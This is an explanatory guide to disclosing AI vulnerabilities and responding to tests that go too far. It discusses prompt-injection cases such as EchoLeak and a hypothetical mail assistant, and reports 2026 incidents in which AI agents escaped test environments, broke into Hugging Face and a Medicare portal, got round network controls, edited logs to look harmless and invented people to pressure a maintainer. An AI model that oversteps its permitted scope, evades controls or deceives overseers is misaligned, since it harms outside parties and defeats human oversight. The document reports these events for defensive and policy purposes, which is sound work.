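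These periods may be too short for many maintainers. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635, and some reports were only days old, so the lack of a patch doesn't mean a report was ignored. Still, the figures suggest that finding flaws has become much faster than repairing them. Anthropic changed its rules because of the pace and scale of AI discovery, which could help attackers find the same flaws sooner but also leaves maintainers with more work.

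Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding before it discloses the details. The mail tester could publish a hash of the finished report to prove when they had it, without revealing that it concerns a mail assistant.

### ChatGPT's training data, 2023

On 11 July 2023, researchers found that a type of prompt made ChatGPT repeat passages of its training data word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that they recovered more than 10,000 such passages for about $200 in usage fees. Some contained real people's contact details.

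The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August and first made their findings public on 28 November, 90 days later. They openly described the prompt but blacked out the personal details in the example they showed.

The fix is hard to date. In early December, users noticed that ChatGPT had begun to flag requests of that kind. Nasr and colleagues had already explained that blocking the prompt wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because the model had memorised the text and a different prompt might still extract it.

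If the researchers had waited for a complete repair, this finding could have stayed secret indefinitely. The fixed deadline worked better, although they took seven weeks to report a flaw that exposed personal information. A short warning in July would have given OpenAI more time without delaying the paper.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025

EchoLeak was a real vulnerability similar to the mail-assistant flaw. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found that an email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's private data without the user clicking on anything.

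Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft repaired the service in May, and customers did not have to install anything. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated it critical and said it had affected no customers.

Aim Labs withheld the whole finding for about five months, then explained how the attack had got past each of Copilot's safeguards. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Fortune that Microsoft had tried to fix the problem in April but discovered related problems in May, and that Aim had waited to publish until the fix was complete.

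A 90-day deadline would have run out in April, or on 1 May at the latest. If Aim Labs had published the full attack then, attackers might have used it while Microsoft was still working on the fix. Waiting was the better choice because Microsoft was making progress, though Aim Labs couldn't have been sure in January that it would.

### Publishing a flaw that is only partly repaired

Each of the three positions is hard to apply to a flaw that no single patch can fix. Immediate publication gives attackers a method that the owner may need months to weaken. A fixed deadline may arrive while the attack still works one time in ten. Under a consent rule, the owner can always say that work is continuing, and the finder has no obvious point at which to disagree.

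The last problem is serious because a complete fix may never come. Google has doubted that anyone can fully prevent jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be true, because other classes remain after one is blocked.

It helps to set separate publication dates for the description and the payload. The description tells users what could happen to their data and what they can do about it, so it should come out after a fixed period even if the repair is incomplete. An owner who can show progress, as Microsoft could in April 2025, should get a short extension. The payload is useful mainly to engineers, other researchers and attackers. It should stay private until the attack rarely works and the makers of similar products have had time to check theirs, and some payloads should never be published.

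Suppose the mail assistant's maker adds a filter in December, and a retest brings the success rate down from 15 in 20 to 2 in 20. The maker agrees to publication on 4 January. The tester's notice could read:

> In October 2026, an email from a stranger could make this assistant send them mailbox data. The attack worked in 15 of 20 trials between my own accounts. After the maker's changes in December, it worked in 2 of 20, so some risk remains. Turning off mail sending in the assistant's settings prevents this attack. I reported the flaw on 6 October. I'm not publishing the test message, because it still works occasionally and other assistants may have the same flaw.

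The maker may not like the number 2 in that notice, but without it users would reasonably assume the problem was over and leave mail sending turned on.

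## What to do when a test has gone too far

Sometimes a test goes beyond its permission. A tester may mistype an address, or an AI agent may keep working after it should have stopped. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and a UK government institute attacked systems and people without consent.

Suppose an AI agent had run the mail trials under the tester's supervision. On 8 October, two days after sending the report, the tester reads the agent's log and finds that the agent continued after trial 20 and sent the same message to account C, which belongs to a stranger. C's assistant followed the instructions in the hidden text, found no marker, and mailed part of an invoice to account A instead.

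### Stopping and securing the record

The tester should first make sure nothing is still running. Telling the agent to stop may not be enough, because it may have started other jobs. It's safer to cut off its network access and change the passwords to A and B. Shutting everything down can take longer than expected. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, the company reported that it had shut down a whole family of models by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

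The tester should save the full log, including failed actions, somewhere the agent can't alter it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged it in public.

As with the stranger's payslip in the earlier example, the tester should describe the invoice in the record without reproducing it. Once the maker agrees, or immediately if the programme's rules require it, the tester should delete the message from account A and any copy in the agent's transcript, and confirm the deletion in writing.

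### Leaving the affected system alone

C's inbox still contains the hidden text, and C's assistant may obey it again tomorrow morning. Sending a second hidden message telling the assistant to delete the first would be another attack on a stranger, and it would destroy evidence the maker needs. The maker can remove the original message. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there.

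The steps are different if the tester's own account has published something that is still doing harm. During one Anthropic test, a model put a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A tester who finds that their account has published such a package should save a copy, take the package down at once and tell the registry.

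The owner also needs a list of everything the test touched, including messages sent, files and accounts created, data copied, and any passwords or keys the agent saw. On 19 July, agents using another OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's internal storage, and used it to regain administrator access. If a key is missing from the list, its owner may not know to replace it.

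### Telling the owner and correcting the report

The tester should phone the maker's security team if it has a number, and follow up in writing the same day. The maker can work out who owns account C and tell them. The notice might read:

> Subject: INCIDENT: my test reached another customer's mailbox
>
> On 6 October at 11:40 UTC, an AI agent I was supervising sent my test message to another customer's account. The assistant on that account emailed part of an invoice to my account A. I found this in the log at 09:10 UTC today and have shut the agent down. The message may still be in the customer's inbox and could trigger the assistant again. I haven't tried to remove it. Please tell me when I can delete the invoice from account A. The agent sent one message outside my accounts. It created no files or accounts there and read no passwords. I've attached the log, encrypted, with the customer's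 address. This corrects my report of 6 October, in which I said I had stopped after trial 20 and seen nobody else's data.

Using the word "incident" in the notice should keep it out of the queue for ordinary vulnerability reports. Any correction should go to everyone who received the original report, with its own date. OpenAI's first public notice about Hugging Face (2026) gives its later updates separate dates.

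### How silence affects legal protection

Microsoft's safe harbor covers accidental breaches of its bounty terms, so the tester might still be protected. But OpenAI's bounty rules require testers to report exposed data immediately. A tester who notices the message to C and waits a week has knowingly broken that rule, and can no longer describe the whole incident as an accident.

The delay would also count against the tester when the company judges their good faith, as would editing the log or leaving account C out of the report. The company may also find the message in its own records before the tester reports it. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

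Prompt notice doesn't guarantee protection. The maker's promise doesn't bind the owner of account C, and the maker may still refuse a bounty. The notice is also a written admission, so an outside tester may want to speak to a lawyer before sending it. It's reasonable to phone one that afternoon, but not to wait for an appointment next week, because C's mail could leak again in the meantime. The tester can send a two-line warning about the message in C's inbox straight away.

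### Four cases from 2026

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off. Agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they gained administrator-level access and downloaded four private code repositories.

Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

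In its own review, OpenAI discovered an earlier case. In June, an internal agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The dates below come from documents tabled in parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

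AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

| Case | When it happened | When the testing organisation learned of it | When the affected party was told | When the public was told |
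|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July; one still not reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September; staff saw the email on 11 September | Late September |
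| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before 4 August; exact date not given | 4 August |

Cyber Daily gives the date of AISI's announcement.

### Slow detection and slow notice

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found the link to the company. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying all the incidents, and AISI told GitHub within a week. OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell the Australian government about Medicare. One reason for the difference may be that Hugging Face had already announced a break-in and was investigating it, while nobody in the Australian government knew there was anything to look for.

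OpenAI sent the Medicare notice to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The email looked like an ordinary vulnerability report, although it described an incident. In it, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and wrote that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. OpenAI also explained that the model had used this method to read internal files and create a test file. The government was slow too, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

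Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that staff had treated the matter as a technical problem and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He accepted that this wasn't good enough. OpenAI will now notify affected parties before it fully understands what happened, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, which cites the BBC. Kwon said the company had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

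Contacting a technical counterpart is sensible, and that person may need to act before any minister does. But OpenAI had other ways to make sure somebody read the message. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing Guardian Australia, reports criticism that the company didn't raise the breach at the meeting.

In three of the four cases, most of the delay came before anyone at the testing organisation noticed the problem. The Medicare breach went undetected for up to eight weeks and Anthropic's earliest incident for about three months. Reporting the incidents faster once they were found would have helped less than having someone watch the agents as they worked.

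OpenAI had earlier warnings about the agents in its cyber tests. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. METR and Redwood Research later published an independent analysis at OpenAI's request, but its scope excluded the June decision. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

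### Faulty set-ups and misbehaving models

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. It had told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that supplied the environment, Claude did have internet access and was no longer in a simulation once it began looking for its target. In one test, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. A person given the same briefing might well have attacked the real company.

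That doesn't explain everything Claude did. In each of the four runs that affected the same company, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but didn't stop. A newer research model stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

AISI intended its agents to have internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt led them to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep, but agents also overstepped when they had the instructions they needed. It is unclear to what extent they believed the exercise was fictional.

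Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The counts imply that it overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the apparently large difference between the models may not be reliable.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was as much a failure of alignment (the models didn't act as their makers intended) as of security. The research model most responsible had been trained to be highly persistent.

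The agents could reach outsiders because of how the test was set up, and much of what they did next came from the models' behaviour. A tester who rents a model from another company can't retrain it, but can control its accounts, tools and network connection.

### Limits for automated testers

The tester should still write "use only accounts A and B, and stop after the first success" in the agent's instructions. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if its prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Neither Anthropic nor AISI had given its agents an explicit ban, so their incidents don't show whether one would have worked.

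But agents got past stronger barriers than an instruction in a prompt. They found ways around OpenAI's network controls, which blocked internet access, and around the Medicare portal's refusal of some requests. Telling an agent to leave real systems alone also does little if it believes every system it can see is fictional.

For the mail test, giving the agent only the passwords for A and B isn't enough, because it could still send mail from A to anyone. The network should allow connections only to the mail service, and a separate program should handle sending. That program would accept at most 20 messages, all from A to B, and refuse any other action. The message to C would then fail even if the agent tried to send it.

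Before the first trial, the tester should try to break these limits from the agent's own machine by opening an outside web page and messaging a third account that they own. If either attempt works, the test isn't ready. Anthropic lists checking all internet routes in advance as one of the measures that could have exposed its mistake.

A blocked action should pause the agent and alert a person, because an agent that keeps getting blocked may look for another route. The agent also needs permission to report that it couldn't finish. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. It's also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds to the alert. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

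A supervisor should approve each further step the agent takes, but not each message. Someone who has to approve twenty identical messages will probably stop reading after the first few, so the supervisor can approve the batch once and decide separately on anything new, such as another recipient, different wording or an attachment. The supervisor should see the exact action the agent proposes, because the agent's summary might leave out the recipient's address. The stopping test for human testers also applies here.

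These limits make some tests less realistic. AISI gave its agents open internet access because human attackers have it, and an agent confined to a few approved sites might appear less capable than it is. AISI now plans tighter network controls and wants staff to justify internet access for each test. The mail test remains almost as realistic under these limits because it needs only two mailboxes.

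### Who answers for the agent

Every automated test needs a named person who has read the permission, can stop the agent and will contact anyone the test affects. In the mail test, that person is the tester who launched it. When they contact the owner of account C, they can't use the model's choice of address as an excuse, because they gave the model the means to send the message.

When several organisations run a test together, each may assume that another has checked the limits. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a good rule for the named person. The model's developer may still be at fault for how the model behaved, but the two can sort that out after telling the people affected.

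The named person also needs the authority to act. OpenAI plans to define who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Settling this before a test makes sense because an on-call engineer may otherwise be reluctant to stop a senior colleague's experiment.

Criminal responsibility is less clear, partly because hacking offences often require intent. The Australian Federal Police did not investigate the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The lack of an investigation therefore doesn't show that the access was lawful.

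In November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. The government will consider making it an offence for a company to fail to prevent serious misconduct by its AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This is weaker than what CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports, which is that companies will have to disclose such incidents immediately. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendation sets no start date.

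HeadTopics also reports that companies that disclose promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This would encourage them to come forward early, much as a safe harbor does for an individual tester. The protection would work only if the deadline ran from when a company learned of an incident and the company recorded that time.
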